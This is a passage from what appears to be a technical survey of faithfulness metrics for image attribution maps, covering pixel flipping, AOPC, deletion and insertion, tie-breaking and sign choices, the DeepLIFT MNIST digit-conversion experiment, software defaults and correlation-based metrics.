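5. Mask the highest-ranked group with the chosen replacement. Leave it masked, mask the next group as well, and continue for L steps.
6. Run the classifier after every step and record f. If the replacement is random, repeat steps 5 and 6 with fresh noise and average the results.
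7. Reduce each masking curve to one number and average over the images.
8. Put control orderings, such as a random one, through steps 5 to 7.

This procedure has many names. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats deletion, insertion and several other tests as variations on pixel flipping, the test that Bach and colleagues ran on MNIST digits. The variations differ in the choices made at each step, and most of those choices can change the result.

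### From a curve to a number

Let x⁽⁰⁾ be the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k masking steps. Samek and colleagues summarise the curve by the area over it, the AOPC:

AOPC = average over images of (1/(L+1)) · Σₖ₌₀…L [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

The term for k = 0 is always zero. A higher AOPC is better, because it means that the score fell early.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced deletion and insertion. Deletion is the area under the removal curve, so lower is better. Insertion starts from an emptied image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, write both areas as plain averages. If z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the emptied image after k steps of restoration,

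Deletion = (1/L) · Σₖ₌₁…L f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

Insertion = (1/L) · Σₖ₌₁…L f(z⁽ᵏ⁾)

For a single image, therefore, AOPC = L/(L+1) · (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − Deletion). Every method starts from the same f(x⁽⁰⁾), so AOPC and deletion rank methods identically if they use the same steps, replacement and recorded output.

The function y = min(1, i₁ + i₂) from the previous section illustrates what these numbers measure. All three pixels equal 1, the third does not affect y, and masking sets a pixel to black, or 0.

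| Order | Scores as pixels go | AOPC | Deletion | Scores as pixels return | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i₁, i₂, i₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| i₁, i₃, i₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| i₃, i₁, i₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

Masking only i₁ leaves the score at 1, as does masking only the irrelevant i₃, so a test that stopped after one pixel could not distinguish them. The difference appears at the second step, when the order that starts with i₁ and i₂ has removed all the evidence.

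Removal does not distinguish the last two orders, because in both of them one useful pixel stays in place until the last step. Restoration distinguishes them at the first step, since restoring i₁ brings the score back to 1 and restoring i₃ leaves it unchanged. But restoration misses the difference between the first two orders, because once i₁ is back, restoring i₂ does not raise the score further. It is therefore worth reporting both tests.

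The area also depends on whether it includes the starting point. Petsiuk and colleagues include it. With straight lines between the points, this makes the deletion area of the first order 0.50 instead of 0.33. The difference shrinks as the number of steps grows, but areas from two programs with coarse steps may not be comparable.

### Ties

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule give this function the attributions (0.5, 0.5, 0), which rank i₃ last, giving the AOPC of 0.50. Gradient-times-input and occlusion give (0, 0, 0). These maps don't rank the pixels, so their score depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the sorting routine keeps tied pixels in their original order (i₁, i₂, i₃), the AOPC is 0.50, the same as for integrated gradients. If it reverses them, the AOPC is 0.25. The average over all six possible orders is 0.33, which is also the expected score of a random control ordering.

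Another common way to write the mask is to cover every pixel whose attribution is at least as large as the k-th largest value, instead of taking exactly k pixels. Yoshikawa and Iwata use both forms and note that they are equivalent except when values tie. When all three attributions are zero, the threshold form masks the whole image at the first step. The scores are then 1, 0, 0, 0 and the AOPC is 0.75, which is higher than any true ranking of these pixels can reach.

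Real attribution maps contain many tied scores. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives a score of zero to every black pixel, which covers most of an MNIST image. The order in which those pixels are masked affects the result whenever the replacement isn't black. Methods that score whole regions give every pixel in a region the same score. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several draws prevents a blank map from getting a better result because of the order in which the array stores its pixels.

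### Which class and which output

Samek and colleagues follow the class that the network predicts, so the test needs no labels. Following the true class gives the same result on every correctly classified image. On a misclassified image, the true class may start with a probability so close to zero that no ranking can lower it much. Such images add the same tiny deletion area to every method, which makes the methods harder to tell apart. *Learn to Rank* reports results for both choices of class.

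Recording the probability instead of the logit changes the shape of the curve. In a two-class classifier with logits of 10 and 0, the probability of the first class is 0.99995. If masking one group of pixels lowers the first logit to 5, the probability is still 0.993, and if masking a second group lowers it to 0, the probability drops to 0.5. Both groups lower the logit by 5, but nearly all of the drop in probability occurs when the second is masked. However, a logit can also fall because masking lowers all the logits together, without changing the decision. Logits also have no common scale, so images with large logits can dominate an average over the dataset.

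The test should record the same output that the maps explain. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph with a car and a locomotive. In a map of the raw score for "passenger car", both vehicles count as evidence for the class. In a map of the log-odds of that class against all others, the locomotive counts as evidence against it. If both maps are right, masking the locomotive should lower the raw score and raise the probability. A test that recorded the probability would therefore penalise the first map, even though it correctly explains the raw score.

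### Colour channels and signs

A colour pixel has three attributions, and the rule for combining them can move the pixel from one end of the ranking to the other. If the attributions are +3, −3 and 0, their sum is 0, but their Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 4.2. The sum suits maps of contributions, because contributions add up and masking replaces all three values at once. A norm discards the sign, so it suits gradients better when the size of an effect matters but its direction doesn't. If two methods use different rules, the test compares the rules as well as the methods.

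The sign of an attribution also affects the ranking. A signed ranking puts evidence for the class first and evidence against it last, while an absolute ranking puts large attributions of either sign first. In the four-pixel linear model from the opening section, both rankings use the same correct attributions, but their AOPCs differ. The signed order, A, D, B, C, has an AOPC of 2.08. The absolute order masks the negative pixel, C, third, which raises the score from 0.2 back to 1.0 and lowers the AOPC to 1.82.

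The signs of the attributions matter even more when the goal is to change one class into another. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) introduces FullGrad, which also uses the gradients of the biases, and tests it by removing pixels to turn an MNIST 8 into a 3. The log-odds changed by an average of 12.93 with signed maps and 8.26 with absolute ones, although results varied widely between images. The average for plain gradients was 11.92, so using absolute maps would have ranked FullGrad below plain gradients instead of above them.

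Ranking pixels by absolute value is still reasonable if the aim is to find pixels that affect the score in either direction. Kakati and Puhan sum the three channels and rank by the absolute value of the sum. They smooth their maps for display but run the test on the raw maps, which is worth copying because smoothing changes the ranking. Dividing a map by its largest value, another common step, does not change the ranking.

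### Patches, step size and stopping point

Masking one pixel at a time traces the most detailed curve but requires the most runs of the classifier. On a 224 by 224 image, the full curve takes as many runs as single-pixel occlusion. For five methods and 1,000 images, that comes to about 250 million runs, against 1.1 million if each step masks 224 pixels. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) also object in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that removing one or a few pixels can have adversarial effects, disturbing the network out of proportion to the information lost. Large steps require fewer runs but make curves harder to tell apart. Kakati and Puhan mask 10% of the pixels at a time, or about 5,000. If two methods destroy the prediction within the first 3% of pixels, such a curve cannot show which was faster.

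The tester can mask scattered pixels in order of rank or mask whole patches. Masking by rank takes the next few hundred pixels at each step, wherever they lie, which keeps the detail of the map but can leave a fine speckle over the image. To mask patches, the tester divides the image into squares, adds up the attributions in each and masks whole squares. This removes an eye or a wheel more cleanly, but positive and negative attributions cancel within a square, and the test doesn't reward fine detail in the map. A third option is to mask superpixels, which are segments that follow the edges in the image.

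Many testers stop before removing every pixel, because all rankings end at the same score and the order of the unimportant pixels is of little interest. Yoshikawa and Iwata cite studies that stop at 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. The stopping point can change which method scores best. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, measured the area of the drop in the logit on VGG16, a standard image classifier, up to 5% and up to 20% of the pixels. At 5%, DeepLIFT beat a guided-backpropagation map taken from the network's fifth layer by 0.281 to 0.240, where higher is better. At 20%, the guided-backpropagation map was ahead by 2.091 to 1.945. Reporting the curve, or at least two stopping points, keeps the result from depending on a single arbitrary cut-off.

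### Removing or restoring, from the top or the bottom

Masking the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) tests whether the top-ranked pixels are necessary for the classifier's score. Masking the least relevant first (LeRF) tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient alone, because they are masked last. With a good ranking, the MoRF curve falls early and the LeRF curve stays high. In the three-pixel example, i₁ is sufficient to keep the score at 1 but not necessary, because i₂ can take its place.

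Insertion is LeRF removal run backwards. According to a catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German research centre DFKI, an image with only its top 100 pixels restored is the same as one with all the other pixels removed. This holds only if both tests use the same replacement, and in the original versions they don't. Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels by setting them to a constant value but insert them into a heavily blurred copy of the image. They blur for insertion because an oval region pasted on a plain canvas might look like a balloon, but not for deletion because the classifier can still fill in a small region that has been blurred.

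Deletion and insertion favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion starts with images close to the original, while insertion starts far from it, with a black image in the paper's own tests. Sharp maps do better on deletion because they single out the few pixels whose removal most reduces the classifier's output. Spread-out maps do better on insertion because they also restore secondary evidence. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first steps largely determine both scores. Both papers prefer deletion because it tests the classifier near the image the map is supposed to explain. That reason is sensible, but deletion cannot detect a single sufficient pixel like i₁.

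Some testers combine the results from the two orders into one number. Kakati and Puhan report the LeRF area minus the MoRF area, and *Learn to Rank* reports insertion minus deletion. For the order i₁, i₂, i₃, with the starting score included in the average, the LeRF area is 0.75 and the MoRF area is 0.50, so the difference is +0.25. For i₃, i₂, i₁, it is −0.25. A random order averages zero, which makes the combined number easy to read, but the two separate areas show where a method gained its advantage.

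### Control orderings

An area under a curve means little without a control, such as masking pixels in random order. Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE, which finds important pixels by darkening random parts of the image, on the classifier ResNet50. RISE got a deletion score of 0.108, against 0.123 for the widely used method Grad-CAM. Their table doesn't include a random ordering, so it doesn't show how much of the drop masking random pixels would have caused.

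The simplest check is to mask pixels from the same map in three orders: highest-scoring first, lowest-scoring first, and random. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) did this and found, as expected, that the classifier's score fell fastest when the highest-scoring pixels were masked first. A stricter control is to run the test with an edge detector. If the edge detector does as well as an attribution method, the method may score well because edges carry information in most photographs.

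Established methods can score worse than random orderings. In *Look at the Variance!*, gradient-times-input had a lower insertion score than the random control on three of four networks, with 0.194 against 0.233 on one of them. Zimmermann and Loho found that on VGG16 a random order scored 1.585 at the 20% mark, ahead of occlusion at 1.217 and of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, at 1.245. Those maps may still carry information, because a random order scatters masked pixels across the whole image and damages edges and textures throughout, while masking by a coarse map such as Grad-CAM++'s removes a compact block and leaves the rest intact. A fairer control for a coarse map would mask random blocks of about the same size. Whether masking pixels or blocks, the tester should average over several random orders, because a single one can score well by chance.

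### The experiment that set the pattern

Samek and colleagues made most of the choices that later studies copied or varied. They compared three kinds of map: the gradient (which they call sensitivity), deconvolution, and LRP. Deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's technique, sends signals back through the network and keeps only the positive ones at each ReLU. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet collection of object photographs, and the scene collections MIT Places and SUN397. One network classified the objects, and a second, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes.

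They divided each image into non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image. At every step they replaced the highest-ranked remaining square with values drawn from a uniform distribution, and after 100 steps they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They chose noise because they count a region as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They repeated the whole process 10 times to average out the randomness. They limited the sample to 5,040 images to reduce computing time, but one ranking on one dataset still required about five million runs of the network. Two such configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

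LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Its epsilon variant scored slightly higher than one that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Deconvolution came second and was clearly better than a random order. The gradient did worst, and on SUN397 its curve was below the random order's. On MIT Places, with the same network, it was better than random, at least initially.

Samek and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. The network was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 photographs lay outside the region of image space that its training covered. Training has not shaped the network's function there, so the small local variations that a gradient describes may mean little. LRP and deconvolution describe broader features and should be affected less. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately, and the two datasets may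 differ in other ways.

A simpler cause also affected the results on every dataset. The test overwrote whole squares with noise, whereas a gradient measures the effect of a small change. Samek and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They also combined the gradient and deconvolution channels with a norm but the LRP channels with a sum, so only LRP's ranking could put evidence against the class at the bottom. All five had worked on LRP. They correctly reply that the test doesn't depend on how LRP conserves its scores, but the result is still specific to this combination of noise, patches and treatment of signs.

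The gap between the methods and the random order was much wider on ILSVRC2012 than on the scenes. In a photograph of an object, the background matters less, so a good ranking can place the important squares first. In a cluttered room, evidence for the class lies almost everywhere, and masking even random squares destroys some of it. AOPC values from different datasets therefore can't be compared directly.

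### Settings in current software

Many researchers now run these tests with Quantus, an open-source Python library of metrics for explanations. Its "region perturbation" metric implements Samek and colleagues' test, but with different defaults. It masks 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels with black, which covers 12.8% of a 224 by 224 image, and records probabilities. Its "pixel flipping" metric masks one pixel per step, also with black, and a third metric masks superpixels with the mean value. All three keep the signs of the attributions unless the user asks for absolute values.

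| Test | Masked at each step | Replacement | Output recorded | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | one 9×9 square | uniform noise | score of predicted class | signed for LRP, unsigned for the others |
| Petsiuk and colleagues, deletion | a chosen number of pixels | constant value | probability | as the map gives it |
| Quantus, region perturbation | one 8×8 square | black | probability | signed |
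| Quantus, pixel flipping | one pixel | black | probability | signed |
| Kakati and Puhan | 10% of the pixels | mean colour, then blur | logit | absolute |
| Zimmermann and Loho | 112 pixels | image mean | logit | signed or absolute, depending on the map |

Anyone who runs the defaults should check that they suit the data. Masking with black doesn't change the black background of a digit, as Wickstrøm and colleagues warn, and in their tests on MNIST, switching from noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first among three methods. The example code in the Quantus documentation passes the dataset's labels to the metric, so a user who copies it tracks the model's score for the true class, not the predicted one. The example also turns on absolute values, which are off by default. Scores can also run in opposite directions. In Quantus, lower is better for pixel flipping, while Zimmermann and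 Loho report the area of the drop, where higher is better. Readers therefore need to know the settings as well as the name of the library.

With so many options, a tester can also adjust the settings, knowingly or not, until a favoured method wins. Two recent studies guard against this by choosing settings on one group of images and reporting results on another. Zimmermann and Loho used 50 images to choose the layer and how to treat signs for several methods, and 566 others for the final comparison. Kakati and Puhan used 1,000 images for each step and named mean-colour replacement as their primary test before the evaluation.

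## A worked case: erasing strokes to turn one digit into another

In the main image experiment of the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues compared attribution methods on MNIST by erasing parts of one digit so that the classifier would favour another. An 8 without its left-hand strokes looks like a 3, and an 8 without its upper right-hand stroke looks like a 6. A good attribution map should highlight those strokes.

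### The network and the erasing rule

The classifier has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a softmax output, and it gets 99.2% of the test images right. Many image classifiers use pooling layers to shrink the picture between convolutions. This one instead uses convolutions that move in steps of more than one pixel, which did not reduce accuracy. Leaving out pooling also avoids a problem for DeepLIFT, because the paper lists how to handle max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, as one of its open questions.

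DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both measure from an all-zero reference, which is a black image. For each test image, every method produces one map for the original class and one for the target class. The ranking uses the difference between them:

S_diff(pixel) = S(pixel, original class) − S(pixel, target class)

The test erases pixels in descending order of this difference. It stops after 157 pixels, which is 20% of the 784 in the image, or earlier if no pixel with a positive difference remains. It then compares the log-odds between the two classes before and after the erasure.

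Suppose an image of an 8 has logits of 9 for "8" and 2 for "6", and erasing strokes changes them to 4 and 5. Before erasing, the log-odds of "8" over "6" are 9 − 2 = 7, so "8" is about 1,100 times as probable as "6". Afterwards, they are 4 − 5 = −1, so "6" is about 2.7 times as probable as "8". The log-odds shift by 8 in favour of "6", with 5 from the fall in the "8" logit and 3 from the rise in the "6" logit.

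This number measures how far the image moved from one class toward the other, not whether the predicted class changed. If the logit for "5" had risen to 7, the classifier would classify the erased image as a 5, but the measured change would still be 8. An image that started with log-odds of 20 would still be classified as an 8 after the same change.

### Ranking by a difference between classes

Ranking pixels by the score for "8" alone finds those that make the image look like an 8, including those that would make it look like a 6 just as much. The example below uses invented numbers and divides the same image into three parts. It assumes that contributions add up, and that a black image has logits of −4 for "8" and −6 for "6".

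| Part of the 8 | Contribution to "8" | Contribution to "6" | Difference | Logits after erasing this part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower loop | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 and −4 |
| Upper left stroke | 2 | 5 | −3 | 7 and −3 |
| Upper right stroke | 5 | −3 | 8 | 4 and 5 |

The lower loop contributes most to "8", so a ranking by that class alone would erase it first. The logits for "8" and "6" would then both fall by 6, leaving the log-odds at 7. Ranking by the difference between the contributions to the two classes puts the upper right stroke first, and erasing it produces the change of 8 calculated above.

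For gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, subtracting one class's map from the other's gives the same result as computing a single map for the difference between the two logits. That difference is the log-odds, the quantity the test measures. The subtraction also cancels DeepLIFT's normalisation across classes, which takes the same amount off a pixel's contribution to every class.

It also matters that only positive differences count. Erasing all three parts would leave a black image with log-odds of 2, a change of only 5, because the upper left stroke was evidence for "6" and erasing it works against the conversion.

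On most images this rule probably matters more than the limit of 157 pixels. An average MNIST image has only about 150 pixels that are not black, and methods with a black reference give every black pixel a score of zero, so they will usually run out of pixels with positive differences before they reach the limit. When that happens, the order of erasing doesn't affect the result, because the test measures the log-odds only once, after all the erasing. The result depends on which non-black pixels have positive differences, so the experiment tests the signs of the differences more than their ranks. This is an inference from the size of the digits, and reporting how many pixels each method erased would test it.

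### Results and the explanations for them

Shrikumar and colleagues ran each conversion on 1,000 test images of the original digit. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule, which treats the positive and negative inputs to each unit separately, did better than the other backpropagation-based methods. Integrated gradients gave similar results with 5 and with 10 intervals, and both were close to gradient-times-input. Guided backpropagation did poorly. Replacing RevealCancel with the Rescale rule on various layers made DeepLIFT perform worse. The paper shows the comparison as box plots and gives no averages in its text, so the size of DeepLIFT's advantage is hard to state.

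The paper's example image is the one on which gradient-times-input or integrated gradients produced their largest change in log-odds when converting an 8 to a 6, so it was not chosen to favor DeepLIFT.

Integrated gradients gave similar results with 5 and 10 intervals, so Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that more intervals would not help. That is reasonable for this test, but the test depends little on the order of the pixels, so similar results do not show that the order would stay the same with more intervals.

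They also infer that saturation and sudden jumps at thresholds are uncommon on MNIST, because gradient-times-input, which ignores both, did as well as integrated gradients, which handles them. If so, the experiment barely tests the two problems that first motivated DeepLIFT. RevealCancel's advantage would then most likely come from units in which positive and negative inputs cancel. Rescale doesn't separate those inputs, and its poorer results fit this reading.

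They tentatively suggest that guided backpropagation has trouble telling classes apart because it discards negative gradients. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer has no effect on the logit for "8" but lowers the logit for "6" by 2 for each unit of its activity. The unit is evidence for "8" over "6", and the gradient of the log-odds gives it a weight of 0 − (−2) = 2. Guided backpropagation changes the −2 to 0 during the backward pass, so the unit contributes nothing to either digit's map or to the difference between them.

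The published comparison has no control ordering. A random order would be a weak control, because most of the pixels it picked would already be black. A better control would be to subtract the average 3 from the average 8 and erase the lit pixels where the difference is largest. This ordering doesn't use the network, so it would show how much of the change in log-odds a method could achieve from the shapes of the two digits alone.

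### Two later studies of the same network

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They repeated the conversion from 8 to 3 on the same trained network, again masking 20% of the pixels, and compared the original and new versions of DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by running the classifier on many partly masked images, while LIME fits a simple linear model to such runs. The estimates closer to Shapley values produced larger changes in log-odds.

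This result supports RevealCancel over Rescale, which the original DeepLIFT used. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) treats both rules as approximations to Shapley values, with one group of inputs per unit for Rescale and two for RevealCancel. More groups are possible, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

This support is weak, however. Lundberg and Lee used 20 images, while the original experiment used 1,000 per conversion. The methods were also applied to different outputs. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the layer before the softmax, while Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the model's output. Lundberg and Lee were also testing their own method, as Shrikumar and colleagues had been.

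Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) report a less favourable result for DeepLIFT in *c-Eval*, using the same network but a different test. They hold the top 10% of pixels fixed and search for the smallest change to the remaining pixels that makes the classifier switch to any other class. This change should be large if the fixed pixels support the prediction. They list the original conversions as 8 to 3, 8 to 6, 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, and compare their own results on images of 4, 8 and 9 with the log-odds results.

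The two tests ranked the methods in the same order, except for DeepLIFT on 4s and 8s. So DeepLIFT's position, the original experiment's best-known result, held for only one of the three digits. The tests don't strictly contradict each other, because the conversion test measures what distinguishes an 8 from one chosen digit, while Vu and colleagues measure what keeps it from being classified as any other digit. But someone who wants to know which pixels support the prediction of an 8 has no clear reason to prefer the method that did best on the conversion test.

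Vu and colleagues also object that the log-odds test came without detailed analysis and applies only to small greyscale images. The second objection is too broad, because log-odds and class differences work for any classifier with a softmax output. But erasing doesn't have the same meaning in a photograph, which has no blank background colour that stands for the absence of a stroke.

### Black as background, reference and replacement

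In these digit images, black is the background, the reference for the attributions and the replacement for erased pixels. This makes the test unusually clean, because erasing a stroke leaves ordinary background and a method with a black reference estimates the effect of the same change the tester makes.

It also means the test can remove strokes but never add them. The four conversions work within this limit because a 3 or a 6 fits roughly inside an 8, and a 1 fits inside a 9 or a 4. Turning a 3 into an 8 would require filling the gaps on its left side. The maps of Bach and colleagues show those gaps as evidence for "3". Methods with a black reference score them as zero, however, and erasing them would change nothing.

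Studies with other set-ups have found evidence in such gaps:

- Vu and colleagues describe an image of a 4 in which the black area at the top is essential, because white pixels there would turn it into another digit. Of the eight methods they tried, only SHAP marked that area as important.
- Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, used the average pixel strength as the reference instead of black, on a network that tells 3s from 8s. They looked at a 3 that the network had read as an 8 and an 8 that it had read as a 3. The top-ranked pixels included unlit ones and were those that could form the opposite digit.
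- Ancona and colleagues, whose scaling of MNIST makes zero a mid-grey, found that integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty centre of a handwritten 0. Replacing pixels with this grey one at a time, they found that a ranking by single-pixel occlusion changed the class score faster at first. After about 20 pixels, integrated gradients had the larger effect. They suggest that no single empty pixel matters much, but that many of them matter together.

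The erasing test cannot reward any of these findings and may penalise them. A method that ranks black pixels highly uses up its 157 erasures on pixels that are already black. By inference, this could apply to guided backpropagation, whose usual form does not multiply by the pixel's value. Shrikumar and colleagues mention multiplying it by the input only for their DNA experiments. If its MNIST maps included background pixels, part of its poor result came from the erasing rule rather than the discarded gradients. Repeating the test with every map restricted to lit pixels would separate the two causes.

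A test can also add strokes by moving pixel values towards those in a real image of the target digit. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) does this to turn a 1 into a 7. It changes the 109 pixels that differ between the two images in order of attribution and records the probability of "7" after each change. Every method changes the same 109 pixels, so any gap between the curves comes only from the order. The test also includes two control orderings, a random one and one that changes the pixels with the largest differences first. However, the result depends on which image of a 7 the tester chooses.

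### Which DeepLIFT later software computes

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel at every layer performed best on MNIST, as confirmed in the README of the original code, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*. Most other software that offers "DeepLIFT" computes the Rescale version.

| Software | Rule behind "DeepLIFT" |
|---|---|
| Original code | Rescale, RevealCancel or a mixture |
| innsight, for the R language | Rescale or RevealCancel |
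| Captum, for PyTorch | Rescale |
| DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues | Rescale |
| DeepExplainer, in the SHAP library | Rescale, on the layer types in the DeepLIFT paper |
| PyHealth, for medical data | Rescale |

Captum's *DeepLift* does not yet include RevealCancel, which its documentation lists for "later releases". The rule is missing because most of these programs override the gradient at each nonlinearity, as Ancona and colleagues proposed, and at that point they have only the total input to the unit. Rescale needs only that total, but RevealCancel also needs its positive and negative parts. The README describes RevealCancel as hard to implement this way. The exception is innsight, which lets the user choose either rule, according to its documentation by bips-hb.

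Benchmarks have inherited the same restriction. Ancona and colleagues state that they analyse only Rescale. According to the README, a 2018 comparison of explanation methods for text by Poerner and colleagues also used only Rescale. Rescale usually gives results close to those of integrated gradients. If a study using only Rescale finds that "DeepLIFT" performs as well as integrated gradients, that neither confirms nor contradicts the MNIST result, because RevealCancel did better than Rescale in that experiment.

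Repeating the experiment takes some care even with the original code. The repository includes a notebook that reproduces the MNIST figures, but the developers tested the code with TensorFlow 1.14 and Keras 2.2.4, which are now very old. The quick-start example in the README uses the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel recommended for DNA sequences. It also explains the last layer's output, although the developers recommend using the layer before a softmax in the comment above that line. A user who copies the example for an MNIST classifier will therefore explain probabilities instead of logits, and will use a different mixture of rules from the one that scored best in the experiment.

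In Captum, the trap is the reference, which is zero unless the user supplies another, and zero may not be black after preprocessing.

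## Choosing a metric and knowing what it measures

Researchers use "faithfulness" for several different measurements. Suppose an attribution map gives one pixel 0.5, another 0.3, and every other pixel less. A tester could check whether these two pixels should rank highest, whether they are necessary for the classifier's prediction, whether they are sufficient for it without the rest of the image, or whether masking both lowers the class score by 0.8. A map can pass one of these checks and fail the others, so calling one method "more faithful" than another means little without naming the check.

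| Metric | Pixels masked | What it uses from the map | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score drop at a fixed k | the top k | which pixels are in the top k | the top pixels are necessary |
| Remaining score at a fixed k | all except the top k | which pixels are in the top k | the top pixels are sufficient |
| Deletion, AOPC | the top pixels, in growing groups | the order | necessary pixels come first |
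| Insertion, least relevant first | the bottom pixels, in growing or shrinking groups | the order | sufficient pixels come first |
| Single-pixel faithfulness correlation | one pixel at a time | the relative sizes of the numbers | larger attributions go with larger drops |
| Sensitivity-n, subset correlation | groups of n pixels | the numbers, or their relative sizes | summed attributions match or track the drop |
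| Infidelity | whatever the tester chooses | the numbers | the map predicts the size of each drop |

### Necessary pixels and sufficient pixels

Picard and colleagues prove that, on a linear model, the methods that do best on deletion, which tests necessity, also do best on insertion, which tests sufficiency. Each pixel contributes the same amount whatever else is visible, so the pixels that lower the score most when masked also preserve it best when kept.

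This link breaks when pixels interact. In the earlier example min(1, i₁ + i₂), either pixel is sufficient and neither is necessary. With min(i₁, i₂), both pixels are necessary and neither is sufficient on its own.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines sufficiency and necessity for sets of pixels. A sufficient set produces the original class when every other pixel is masked, and a necessary set changes the class when it alone is masked. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set meets the same condition. If the classifier chooses the class only when min(1, i₁ + i₂) equals 1, then {i₁} and {i₂} are each sufficient sets, and the only necessary set is {i₁, i₂}.

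Adding more of the original photograph to a sufficient set of pixels can change the predicted class. Kelly and Chockler show this with a photograph that ResNet50 classifies as "ladybug" when the whole image is visible. A small set of its pixels is also sufficient for "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the class to "eft", a young newt. An insertion curve can therefore fall as well as rise, and a good result at one number of pixels doesn't guarantee a good result at the next.

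A set of pixels can also be enough to produce the same class without preserving the network's confidence. In another photograph, of a washbasin, the network's confidence is 0.6. A very small set of pixels still produces "washbasin" as the top class, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set, both sufficient and necessary, reaches 0.757, higher than for the whole image. A tester would therefore accept the smaller set when recording the class but reject it when recording the probability.

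Two tests of sufficiency can also disagree about which method is better. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with iGOS++, which searches for a good mask, on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, up to 90% of the image, iGOS++ had the larger area under the probability curve, 59.3 against 54.0. When they kept only the top 10% of pixels, integrated gradients preserved more of the class probability, 51.0% against 42.8%. The same reversal occurred on a second transformer. Both tests used the same images and maps, but the first replaced masked pixels with the mean colour and the second with noisy values interpolated from neighbouring pixels. The reversal could come from this difference as well as from the number of pixels kept.

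Trędowicz and colleagues' own method, SEAMS, looks for a compact mask that preserves the model's output. Extending its search from 50 to 500 steps raised the least-relevant-first area from 64.9 to 68.3 but lowered the top-10% result from 79.6 to 73.1. They explain that a longer search produces a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels. If a mask selects only 5% of the image and the test keeps 10%, the map provides little information for choosing the other half of the kept pixels. The fixed k should suit the size of the region the maps are supposed to find.

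### Correlating attributions with score drops

The metrics so far ignore the values of the attributions once they have set the order. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) compares the values themselves with the effects of removing features, on the reasoning that the true influence of a feature is rarely available. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write the test for images as

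F(x) = corrᵢ (Rᵢ, f(x) − f(x with pixel i masked))

Here Rᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, and corr is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. The method's score is the average of F over the images. Masking every pixel of every image would have taken too much computation, so Tomsett and colleagues picked 100 of the 1,024 pixels at random and used the same 100 for all images.

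The four-pixel linear model from the opening section has contributions of 1.8, 0.5, −0.8 and 1.0, which are also the drops in score when each pixel is masked alone. The correlation between the contributions and the score drops is therefore 1. The gradients (2, 5, −4 and 1) have a correlation of 0.64 with the score drops, but taking their absolute values changes it to −0.60.

Single-pixel occlusion gets a perfect score if it uses the test's replacement and records the same output, because its attributions are the drops that the test measures. The metric therefore measures agreement with occlusion, and like occlusion it misses evidence that more than one pixel provides. For example, if the model computes min(1, i₁ + i₂) and both pixels are 1, replacing either one with 0 leaves the output at 1. Every single-pixel drop is then zero, and the correlation is undefined.

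Masking groups of pixels can reveal shared evidence. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, choose a group size n and compute

μ(x) = corr over groups S of size n (Σᵢ∈S Rᵢ, f(x) − f(x with S set to the reference))

They sample the groups at random and caution that the estimate may be inaccurate because the test doesn't include every group. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, so testing every group of even this smallest size takes a lot of computation.

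Neither correlation changes if every attribution is ten times too large or off by the same constant. This makes it easier to compare methods with different scales, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the sum of the attributions in a region predicts the effect of masking it.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues developed a stricter property after seeing the ranking from integrated gradients overtake occlusion's on the handwritten 0 described earlier.

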